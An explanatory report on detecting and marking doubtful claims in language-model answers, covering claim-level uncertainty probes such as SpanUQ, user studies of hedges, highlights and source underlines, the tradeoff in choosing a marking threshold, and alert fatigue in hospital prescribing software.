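Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice of unit with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. Scores for single words are hard to use, because "was" and "a" can't be true or false, and "physicist" looks somewhat doubtful only because other words could have followed "Polish". A single score for the sentence, 0.52 in their example, doesn't show where the problem is. Separate scores for "Polish physicist" (0.08), "the Nobel Prize" (0.12) and "1901" (0.81) show that the problem is the year.

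Usually, another language model splits the passage into claims. It breaks up compound sentences, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself, and records where each claim appears in the text. If the text says that Curie won the prize in 1901, the claim is that whole statement, not the year alone, but the year is the best place to put the mark.

Simpler methods identify claims poorly. When Zhang and colleagues treated each sentence as a unit, they recovered only 48% of the claims, since many sentences contain several. Claims also overlap. For example, "the Nobel Prize" belongs both to the claim that Curie won it and to the claim about the year. A standard tagger gives each word a single label, so it can't represent this overlap, and under 5% of the stretches of text it picked out matched a real claim.

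Obeso and colleagues chose a smaller unit, the entity, meaning a name, date, citation or similar detail. Entities have clear boundaries, so a system can score them as it writes. But many errors are false relations between real things, as in "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", so their labelling process sometimes had to cover a whole phrase.

### SpanUQ

SpanUQ, a system Zhang and colleagues built at Amazon and Northeastern University, uses the compute-heavy step of generating repeated answers only to make training labels. It then trains a probe to predict those labels from a single answer.

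To make the labels, the researchers collected 20,000 prompts and had the model write one main answer and 20 random ones to each. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims, about 15 on average, and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is

$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{supporting answers} + \text{contradicting answers}}$$

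If 12 answers support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't address it, the label $u$ is 4/16, or 0.25. Zhang and colleagues note that one misjudged answer changes the label by at most 0.05, but that holds only if all 20 answers support or contradict the claim. If only four do, a single mistake changes it by 0.25. About 62% of claims had labels below 0.1, and 18% had labels above 0.9.

The probe has to find the claims as well as score them. It averages hidden states from three layers in the middle of the model and passes them to 32 slots, a method borrowed from programs that locate objects in photographs. Each slot learns to identify one stretch of text and outputs its start, its end, the chance that it is a real claim, and an uncertainty score. These stretches can overlap. The system feeds the first estimates back into the slots for a second pass, and the final score is 70% the second estimate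 and 30% the first. It then drops the slots that probably contain no claim. The whole process adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to answer.

SpanUQ found 97% of the labelled claims, and 86% of the stretches of text it proposed matched a labelled claim, though a match required only 30% overlap. Its scores had high AUROCs on five open models, ranging from 0.908 to 0.944 with one training run per model and from 0.884 to 0.930 when averaged over five runs.

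The AUROCs measure how well SpanUQ predicts whether $u$ is at least 0.5. They show that it can tell which claims the model would contradict if asked again. The labels didn't draw on any search engine, reference work or human judgment, so the AUROCs don't measure how well SpanUQ detects false claims.

Zhang and colleagues had five people check 2,000 claims from Qwen3-14B against outside sources. The last column of the table below is calculated from their percentages.

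| Label $u$ | Claims checked | Share false | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Inconsistency is a good sign of error, but the top row still contains about a quarter of all the false claims because so many claims are in it. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly and marked every claim at 0.5 or above would miss 147 of the 373 false claims, or 39%.

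It would also mark 65 true ones. The researchers examined 45 true claims with high labels and found that the model's answers did conflict in 40 cases. The model was unreliable on those points, but its main answer happened to be right. Marking those claims would accurately reflect the model's confidence, but readers who checked them would consider the marks false alarms.

SpanUQ's scores did fairly well against the human judgments. The error rate was 18.6% across all claims and 10.5% after removing the 20% that SpanUQ rated most doubtful. So marking that 20% would have caught about 55% of the false claims, and about half of the marked claims would have been false. With the same number of marks, token entropy would have caught about 35% of the false claims, and random marking 20%.

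### The false claim that every answer repeats

The appendix to *SPANUQ* attributes the 147 missed errors to "confident hallucinations", in which the model gives the same false claim in every sample. This slightly overstates the model's consistency, because a label just under 0.5 means that nearly half of the answers taking a position contradicted the claim. The 91 errors in the top row fit the description better. Zhang and colleagues hope that hidden states may contain signs of doubt that are missing from the text. But SpanUQ's training works against detecting those signs, because a false claim supported by all 20 answers gets a label of zero, and the probe learns to score it as safe.

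Wang measured how often such errors occur on a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three small open models answered each question once and then eight more times. Wrong answers that matched all eight repeats made up 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 14% of Gemma 2 9B's and 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct could detect some of these errors. Among the unanimous answers, Wang's probe had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best signal from the models' output. However, a probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights reached about 0.63 from surface features of the text, so the fair baseline is higher than 0.5. If reviewers checked the 5% of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong, 79% would be wrong, but the reviewers would find only 17% of the errors. The probe's AUROC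 also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a second set of financial questions, where it often did worse than the output signals, so a developer would need a new probe for each task.

The probe's advantage was largest when the model had the right numbers but did the wrong calculation or got the sign wrong. False facts a model picked up in training may be harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors driven by a strong association, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago because the two names often appear together, from errors where the model had little to go on. For Llama 3, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors where the model had little to go on but only 0.48 to 0.69 on association errors, which look much like correctly recalled facts in the model's internal states.

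False associations caused 16% of Llama's mistakes overall but 29% of its mistakes about the most popular subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about most. The Paraguay figure is probably a similar case. If "6.1 million" appears throughout the training text, the model's hidden states for it should look like those for any other well-remembered fact.

Some errors that a model repeats disappear when the question changes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high word probability and low semantic entropy, even though the model could answer correctly in another setting. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite being able to answer correctly, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reworded each question about ten times and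 varied the instructions and the randomness. Of the wrong answers from two small models, 62% became right in at least one version, while 36% stayed wrong in every version with no sign of doubt. Rewording the question may therefore expose errors that repeating it would miss.

Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". The share of errors that stayed wrong with no sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once in most of the other cases. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors. Signals from the model's internal activity were the best at finding these errors, and signals in its wording were the worst. However, a model can be persistently wrong without repeating the same answer. If it names a different wrong city each time, a consistency check would catch the error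 because the answers disagree.

Evidence from outside the model can expose an error however often the model repeats it. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each entity in the models' long answers and labelled it as supported or not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, and caught 72% of the unsupported entities while wrongly marking 10% of the supported ones. The labelling was imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe's overall score mixes errors that a model repeats with errors that vary, so it doesn't show how many of the repeated ones the probe catches.

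A system can also search for evidence when it answers. This is slow and expensive because one sentence may contain tens of claims that each need several searches. Searching also doesn't always help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, though the other methods corrected almost none. To save money, Zhang and colleagues suggest searching only for the claims that a probe rates as doubtful. But people judged 6.3% of the claims to be false among the 40% that SpanUQ rated safest, and a system following that rule would never look them up.

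## What marks change in readers' decisions

Experiments show that marking doubtful claims changes readers' behaviour. Depending on the mark, people become less confident, agree less often or look more things up. But of the six experiments below that scored people's final answers, verdicts or code, only one found a clear improvement.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement alone doesn't show whether people judged well, because they can agree with a wrong answer (overreliance) or disagree with a right one (underreliance). Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and measure agreement separately for the system's right and wrong answers.

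For yes-or-no questions, those two rates determine how often the person is right. If the system is right with probability $q$, and the person agrees with a share $a_R$ of its right answers and a share $a_W$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

Suppose a mark makes people 10 points less likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong. If q is the share of answers the system gets right, people's accuracy changes by 10 × (1 − 2q) points. They gain 4 points if the system is right 30% of the time and lose 8 if it is right 90% of the time. Three of the experiments below used a system that was right exactly half the time. This supplies plenty of errors to study, but it also means that general suspicion has no effect on accuracy. The same suspicion would make users of a good chatbot a lot less accurate.

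People can also agree with a system by coincidence, because they would have given the same answer anyway. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, dealt with this by having people answer first, then read the system's advice and answer again. They counted only the cases in which the advice conflicted with the first answer, and calculated

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of good advice taken}}{\text{share of bad advice taken}}$$

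A ratio of 1 means that people took good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio means that they told the two apart better, but they may still have made poor decisions. Someone who takes 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has a ratio of 2. Someone who takes 90% and 60% has a ratio of 1.5, but makes the right decision more often when half the advice is good (65% of the time, compared with 52.5%).

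Researchers also record whether people check the text, either by logging their clicks and searches or by asking them afterwards. They measure trust with questionnaires, but a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

### Hedging with "I'm not sure, but"

The clear improvement came from an early experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In another group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in a third, half began with an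 impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but...". All participants could search the internet.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

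These figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall result. The people without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is how often people agree with it by coincidence.

First-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" leads to better answers than "it's not clear". An exploratory analysis, shown in the last two columns, suggests that first-person hedges reduced overreliance without causing underreliance.

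This is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. Hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so the hedges couldn't have helped readers identify which answers to reject. The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to look things up, and that what people found helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. However, the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how often they searched or clicked on links.

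The hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Part of the benefit may therefore come from people being more wary of the system in general.

People without AI did at least as well as people who saw hedged answers, and they finished each question faster than the group with unhedged answers (1.6 minutes against 2.1). That result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the rates in the table held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 83% of the time with unhedged answers, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% without AI. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since people learn how far to trust a system, but the ranking can easily change with the AI's accuracy.

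People's own reports of checking sources may not be fully reliable. In the raw data, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it.

### What the model knows and readers don't

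Hedges should help more when they carry information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information readers were missing. Its 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When readers were given the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

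Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. People's confidence followed the hedges closely. It also rose with length, although people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanation was long (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 when they saw only a hedge and the answer). A long explanation can therefore undo some of the caution a hedge produces.

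To see what well-placed hedges would do, the researchers looked at cases where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but the answers people chose did not become more accurate.

A hedge marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't identify a better one. Suppose a model gives its answer to a four-option question a 40% chance of being right. The other three options then average 20% each, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should keep the model's answer even though it is probably wrong. Most participants knew little about the topics, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

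### Highlighted words and scored steps

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and guessed the number of beans in two jars. GPT-4o wrote the advice, and the researchers made good and bad advice equally common. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

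The table shows the LSAT results for cases where the advice conflicted with the person's first answer. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the advice.

| Advice | Good advice taken | Bad advice taken | Ratio | Right choices if half the advice is good | Right choices if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
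| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 55% | 64% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 57% | 53% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, the rate at which people followed bad advice, from 56% to 38%. People also followed good advice less often, but that drop, from 66% to 52%, could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates did not improve significantly. In an experiment where half the advice is bad, the two changes nearly cancel out. If the drop in good advice taken is real, highlighting would lead to worse choices with a system that is usually right.

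Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, which is odd because the same warning appears on every answer. The evidence for this improvement is weak. Its p-value was .04, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean task. Bo and colleagues also made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number, so about two would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

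No version significantly improved final answers on the LSAT questions. Across all groups, people were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62%. Highlighting may have made them worse at judging their own decisions, because their confidence rose more after wrong choices than after right ones. In the bean task, highlighting made people less likely to adopt a helpful estimate outright (30%, down from 47%), and no version improved the ratio.

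Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 people into four equal groups. Three groups saw either shaded words, scores for reasoning steps or a score for the whole answer, and the fourth saw no marks. The set-up closely followed that of Kim and colleagues, with eight medical questions and an AI that answered four of them correctly.

Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about 6 points both when the AI was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). Because the AI was right half the time, these increases roughly cancelled out, and accuracy was almost the same with shading (65%) as without (66%). If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same rise in agreement would make people about 5 points more accurate. Whether a change in agreement improves decisions therefore depends partly on how often the AI is right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest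 that people found the word-level marks reassuring, although a warning should do the opposite.

Showing scores for reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. The scores may not be the only reason, because only this group also saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer.

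Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 65% with scored steps and 62% with a score for the whole answer. Both kinds of score made people less confident in their own answers without making them right more often.

### Marks that tell readers where to act

A mark is easier to use if it points to something the reader can fix. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers, who had up to ten minutes each to repair three pieces of faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find those tokens, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the code, six to each piece,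 and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had edited.

Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text but often picked different parts of it. The probability-based highlights often fell on correct code where the model could have written many things, such as a new variable name. Programmers left 74% of the tokens with probability-based highlights unchanged, but only 35% of those with edit-based highlights. They finished in 8.6 minutes on average with edit-based highlights, 9.6 with probability-based ones and 9.3 with none. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. The code passed 50% of its tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with probability-based ones and 38% with none, but with so few programmers these differences could be due to chance.

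The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key. In one task, the only highlight was on a stray "0", and deleting that character was enough to pass every test. No tool could produce such highlights for code that nobody had corrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest predicting edits from records of programmers' changes to similar code, but they did not test such a predictor. Their experiment shows how much good marks could help and that low word probabilities are a poor substitute for them.

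U-Lens, a system built by Mei and colleagues, came closer to something a company could offer. It gives a reason and a suggested action for each doubt. In a test, 18 participants prepared an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five statements. Each did this once with U-Lens and once with simple labels that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. The same scoring program produced the labels and most of the scores in U-Lens, so better scores probably don't explain the difference in results.

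With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort and frustration. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with labels. These averages are possible with 16 participants but not 18, so two people's records may be missing. People judged the checked statements correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with labels, but the difference was not significant.

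With U-Lens, people got about 1.4 of their five verdicts wrong. Nearly all the statements they checked contained errors, so on average they accepted more than one false statement per text despite having a warning about it. Even so, the averages imply that people recognised at least 3.5 errors per text with U-Lens and at most 3.1 with the labels. The advantage came mainly from which statements people chose to check. U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways at once, including smaller units, a ranked list, explanations and suggested actions, so the test can't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show how either version compares with having no marks.

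In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) marked quotations. Their 26 participants, who included journalists, filmmakers and story consultants, developed climate stories with an AI that quoted from 162 research documents. Both versions of the AI had numbered badges that linked to the sources, and one also underlined the quotes in colour. Green meant the words closely matched the source, yellow that they partly matched, and red that they hardly matched. Clicking on a quote opened the document at the right place.

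Hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, but 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the badges fell from about 90 to 30 in total. The colours did direct attention. Among people who hovered over both kinds of quote, each poorly matched quote got about 3.2 hovers, compared with 0.9 for each well-matched one.

With underlines, people didn't open significantly more source documents (2.6 each, against 1.8 without). They did make more visits of under 30 seconds, which may be long enough to confirm a quote if the document opens at the right passage. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotes with yellow or red underlines, only 6% of all the quotes, and found that 79 (94%) were wrong. The AI had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. But matching words against a known document is much easier than judging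 whether a claim is true, and an accurate quote can still contain a false claim. The researchers didn't measure whether the finished stories had fewer bad quotes.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the signal explains part of the pattern. Both experiments that shaded or highlighted words in prose based the marks on the model's word probabilities, and neither improved readers' answers. Probability-based highlights in code didn't help either. A low word probability often means only that the model could have worded the sentence differently. The marks that clearly helped people tell which parts to question were based on better evidence: earlier corrections by programmers, a comparison with the source, or a score trained on the results of web searches.

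The multiple-choice questions showed that a good signal isn't enough if readers can't act on it. The random hedges, by contrast, contained no information but seem to have helped people who could look up the answer. But being able to search doesn't guarantee success. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the answers right. Confirming a quote or testing a piece of code is much easier than settling a difficult medical question from search results.

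Readers' starting habits probably matter too, because a warning adds less for someone who would have checked anyway. Without any marks, people agreed with 67% of the AI's wrong answers in the 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, but with only 52% in a later experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Nearly all the later participants had university degrees, and many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The answers and the interfaces also differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the public has become more sceptical.

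The effect of the size of the marked unit is harder to isolate. In one experiment, readers behaved differently depending on whether words, reasoning steps or whole answers were marked, but the method of estimating uncertainty and the display also differed between groups. U-Lens did better than labels on sentences when the scores came from the same program, which suggests that marking a precise target helps, although its other features may have caused the difference.

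Explaining the doubt may help less than showing the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. The study found no difference between explanations of the AI's uncertainty and explanations of its verdict in helping people decide when to agree with it, though the researchers had expected the uncertainty explanations to help more. People found the explanations useful as summaries when they fitted the evidence, but the evidence mattered most to their decisions. A note such as "this is the 2022 census count", with a link to newer estimates, gives readers something to judge, while "I'm not certain about this figure" leaves them to find the evidence themselves.

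### What people like and what helps them

Many studies of marks ask people which design they prefer. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw an AI answer that contained errors, next to a source text that they were to treat as correct. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions, which applied three kinds of mark to either phrases or single terms. One kind coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the doubtful parts, and the third added a number to every part.

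People liked colour on every phrase best. It raised their trust in the system from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. They rated these answers easier to check than the plain answer in the first experiment (4.7 against 4.3), but the difference in the second (5.0 against 4.8) could be due to chance. Colouring every term made checking seem easier in the first experiment and harder in the second, where the answers had more terms to colour. Numbers on every term were the least popular design in the second experiment, and people thought they made checking harder.

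Do and colleagues suggest that the marks may have helped people adjust their trust. Those who had at first rated the plain answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, and those who had spotted its problems trusted it more. But the marks may not have caused these shifts, because when researchers group people by unusually high or low first ratings, later ratings tend to move towards the middle even if nothing has changed. The plain version also always came first, so people may have rated the coloured ones higher by comparison.

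Nobody in these experiments had to decide anything. The researchers also created the scores from a known correct text, so the colours were far more reliable than most systems could make them. The ratings show that people like seeing colour throughout a text, but not whether it would help them catch an error or what they would do if a false claim were green.

The next table compares people's opinions of several marks with what the marks did.

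| Mark | What people thought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Less desire to use the system: 2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 without hedges | More right answers |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness | Less bad advice taken on the LSAT, no clear gain in right answers |
| Scored reasoning steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Mostly positive comments | Less checking, no gain in right answers |
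| Underlined quotes (Xu and colleagues) | More trust: 5.1 out of 7, against 4.6 | More attention to bad quotes, no clear rise in sources opened |
| Colour on every phrase (Do and colleagues) | The favourite design | Not measured |
| Edit-based highlights in code (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | More useful than probability-based ones: 3.9 out of 7, against 2.9 | Faster work than with probability-based ones |

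"I'm not sure, but" was the only mark that clearly helped people answer more accurately, and it also made them less keen to use the system. One participant found the hedging AI too non-committal to seem trustworthy. A company that chose its marks by user ratings would probably drop the hedge and colour every phrase, although it would have no evidence that the colours improve decisions.

Readers' opinions still help explain why a mark fails. Some people who saw shaded words called them "visual noise", and others said they didn't understand where the scores came from. The programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted an explanation of each highlight and a way to set the threshold themselves.

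## How many marks to show, and what the unmarked text implies

A detector scores each claim, but someone still has to choose the threshold, the estimated chance of error above which a claim gets marked. If the threshold is low, the system marks many correct claims, and readers may stop taking the marks seriously. If it is high, more errors go unmarked, and readers may assume the unmarked text is safe. This tradeoff gets worse as the model makes fewer mistakes.

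### Two costs from one threshold

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, and its detector marks 75% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. This detector would be slightly better than the best probe Obeso and colleagues tested and much better than SpanUQ, the detector Zhang and colleagues built.

If 10% of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the detector marks 75 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 correct claims. Its precision is 45%, since 75 of its 165 marks are on errors. Of the 835 unmarked claims, 25 (3%) are wrong.

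Now suppose a better model gets only 2% of its claims wrong, and the detector works as well as before. It marks 15 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct claims, for a total of 113 marks with a precision of 13%. The number of errors has fallen by 80%, but the number of marks has fallen by less than a third. False alarms have risen slightly, because there are more correct claims to mark by mistake. Someone who checks every marked claim now has to check 7.5 on average to find one error, up from 2.2.

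In general, if $e$ is the error rate, $t$ the share of errors the detector catches and $f$ the share of correct claims it wrongly marks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,t}{e\,t + (1-e)\,f}$$

The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold for the same detector. The number of false alarms at each catch rate follows from assuming that the scores of correct and wrong claims form two bell curves of equal width.

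| Threshold | Error rate | Marks per 1,000 claims | Marked claims that are wrong | Unmarked claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 92%, wrongly marks 30%) | 10% | 362 | 25% | 1.3% |
| Middle (catches 75%, wrongly marks 10%) | 10% | 165 | 45% | 3.0% |
| High (catches 36%, wrongly marks 1%) | 10% | 45 | 80% | 6.7% |
| Low | 2% | 312 | 6% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 2% | 113 | 13% | 0.6% |
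| High | 2% | 17 | 42% | 1.3% |

At a 10% error rate, the high threshold makes the marks credible but leaves 64 errors unmarked. The low threshold leaves only eight unmarked but marks more than a third of the text. At a 2% error rate, false alarms outnumber real errors even at the high threshold.

Developers should therefore reset the cut-off when the model changes, because a score that meant a 50% chance of error for the old model would mean only about 16% for the new one. The 16% figure assumes that the detector separates right claims from wrong ones as well as it did before. It may not, because the errors that remain in a better model could be mostly the kind that detectors miss.

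### When a mark is worth showing

A mark prompts the reader to check a claim, so it is worth showing when the expected benefit of checking exceeds the cost:

$$p \times h \times r > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $h$ is the harm if the reader relies on it, $r$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, and $c$ is the effort of checking. The threshold for $p$ is therefore $c/(h\,r)$. The idea is old in interface design. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites earlier systems that weighed the expected benefit of interrupting someone against the burden on that person.

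Suppose checking Paraguay's population costs a reader $1 in time and catches a wrong figure 80% of the time. If relying on a wrong figure would cost the reader $10, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1/(10 × 0.8), or 12.5%. If the reader is settling a pub argument and a mistake costs 50 cents, checking isn't worth it even when the figure is certainly wrong. If the reader is ordering vaccines and a mistake costs $100,000, the threshold is one in 80,000, so the reader should check the figure whether or not it is marked. No single threshold suits all three readers, and a chatbot often can't tell which one it is answering. This is a good argument for letting readers set the threshold themselves.

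The rule applies to each claim separately, so some marks can fail it even when the marked claims pass on average. With the middle threshold and a 10% error rate, 45% of marked claims are wrong. The least doubtful of them has only a 17% chance of being wrong, but that still passes the 12.5% test. At a 2% error rate, the least doubtful marked claim has less than a 4% chance of being wrong, so many of the marks waste the reader's time.

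If the developers reset the cut-off to 12.5% for each model, the old model would produce about 200 marks per 1,000 claims and the new one about 34. The detector would catch only half of the new model's errors, compared with 80% of the old one's, but readers would still see fewer unmarked errors, about 10 instead of 20. A developer who insists on catching the same share of errors in every new model will show far too many marks.

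The value of a mark also depends on what the reader already knows. Das and colleagues had 114 people watch sensor readings from four drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. One version of the assistant described every problem in full, while the other left out details that listeners could fill in from an earlier briefing and used the time saved to mention other problems. People who heard the shorter warnings detected more problems. But written marks aren't limited by speaking time in the same way, and a chatbot usually knows much less about its reader than this assistant knew about its listeners.

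The formula omits two other harms of false alarms. Readers may reject a marked claim without checking it, even when it is correct. Each false alarm may also make them take the next mark less seriously.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured what false alarms do to correct answers, though with a puzzle instead of prose. In the puzzle, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see the AI's board. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom saw recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1, which had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. After each move, participants chose to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

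| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted correct and wrong moves equally often. A precise description alone helped a lot, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The researchers then used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves fell by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

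Real systems have no answer key, so another group saw hedges wherever the model's own probabilities were spread widely over the available pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

These hedges reduced acceptance of correct moves more than of wrong ones. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 correct moves that were hedged, and from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones, which was not a significant drop. The figure for correct moves is only a rough estimate, since there were just 13 of them and the researchers didn't test that drop separately.

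Asking the AI to verify a move counted as not accepting it, so some of the falsely hedged moves would have led only to an extra question. Participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. Prose may be harder to judge, because a reader of the Paraguay answer has no target pattern to compare it with.

Newer models would not have solved the problem. Poelitz and colleagues also calculated that if GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, the hedges would cover 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

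### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have long dealt with computer warnings that are mostly unnecessary. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an unusual dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Among inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

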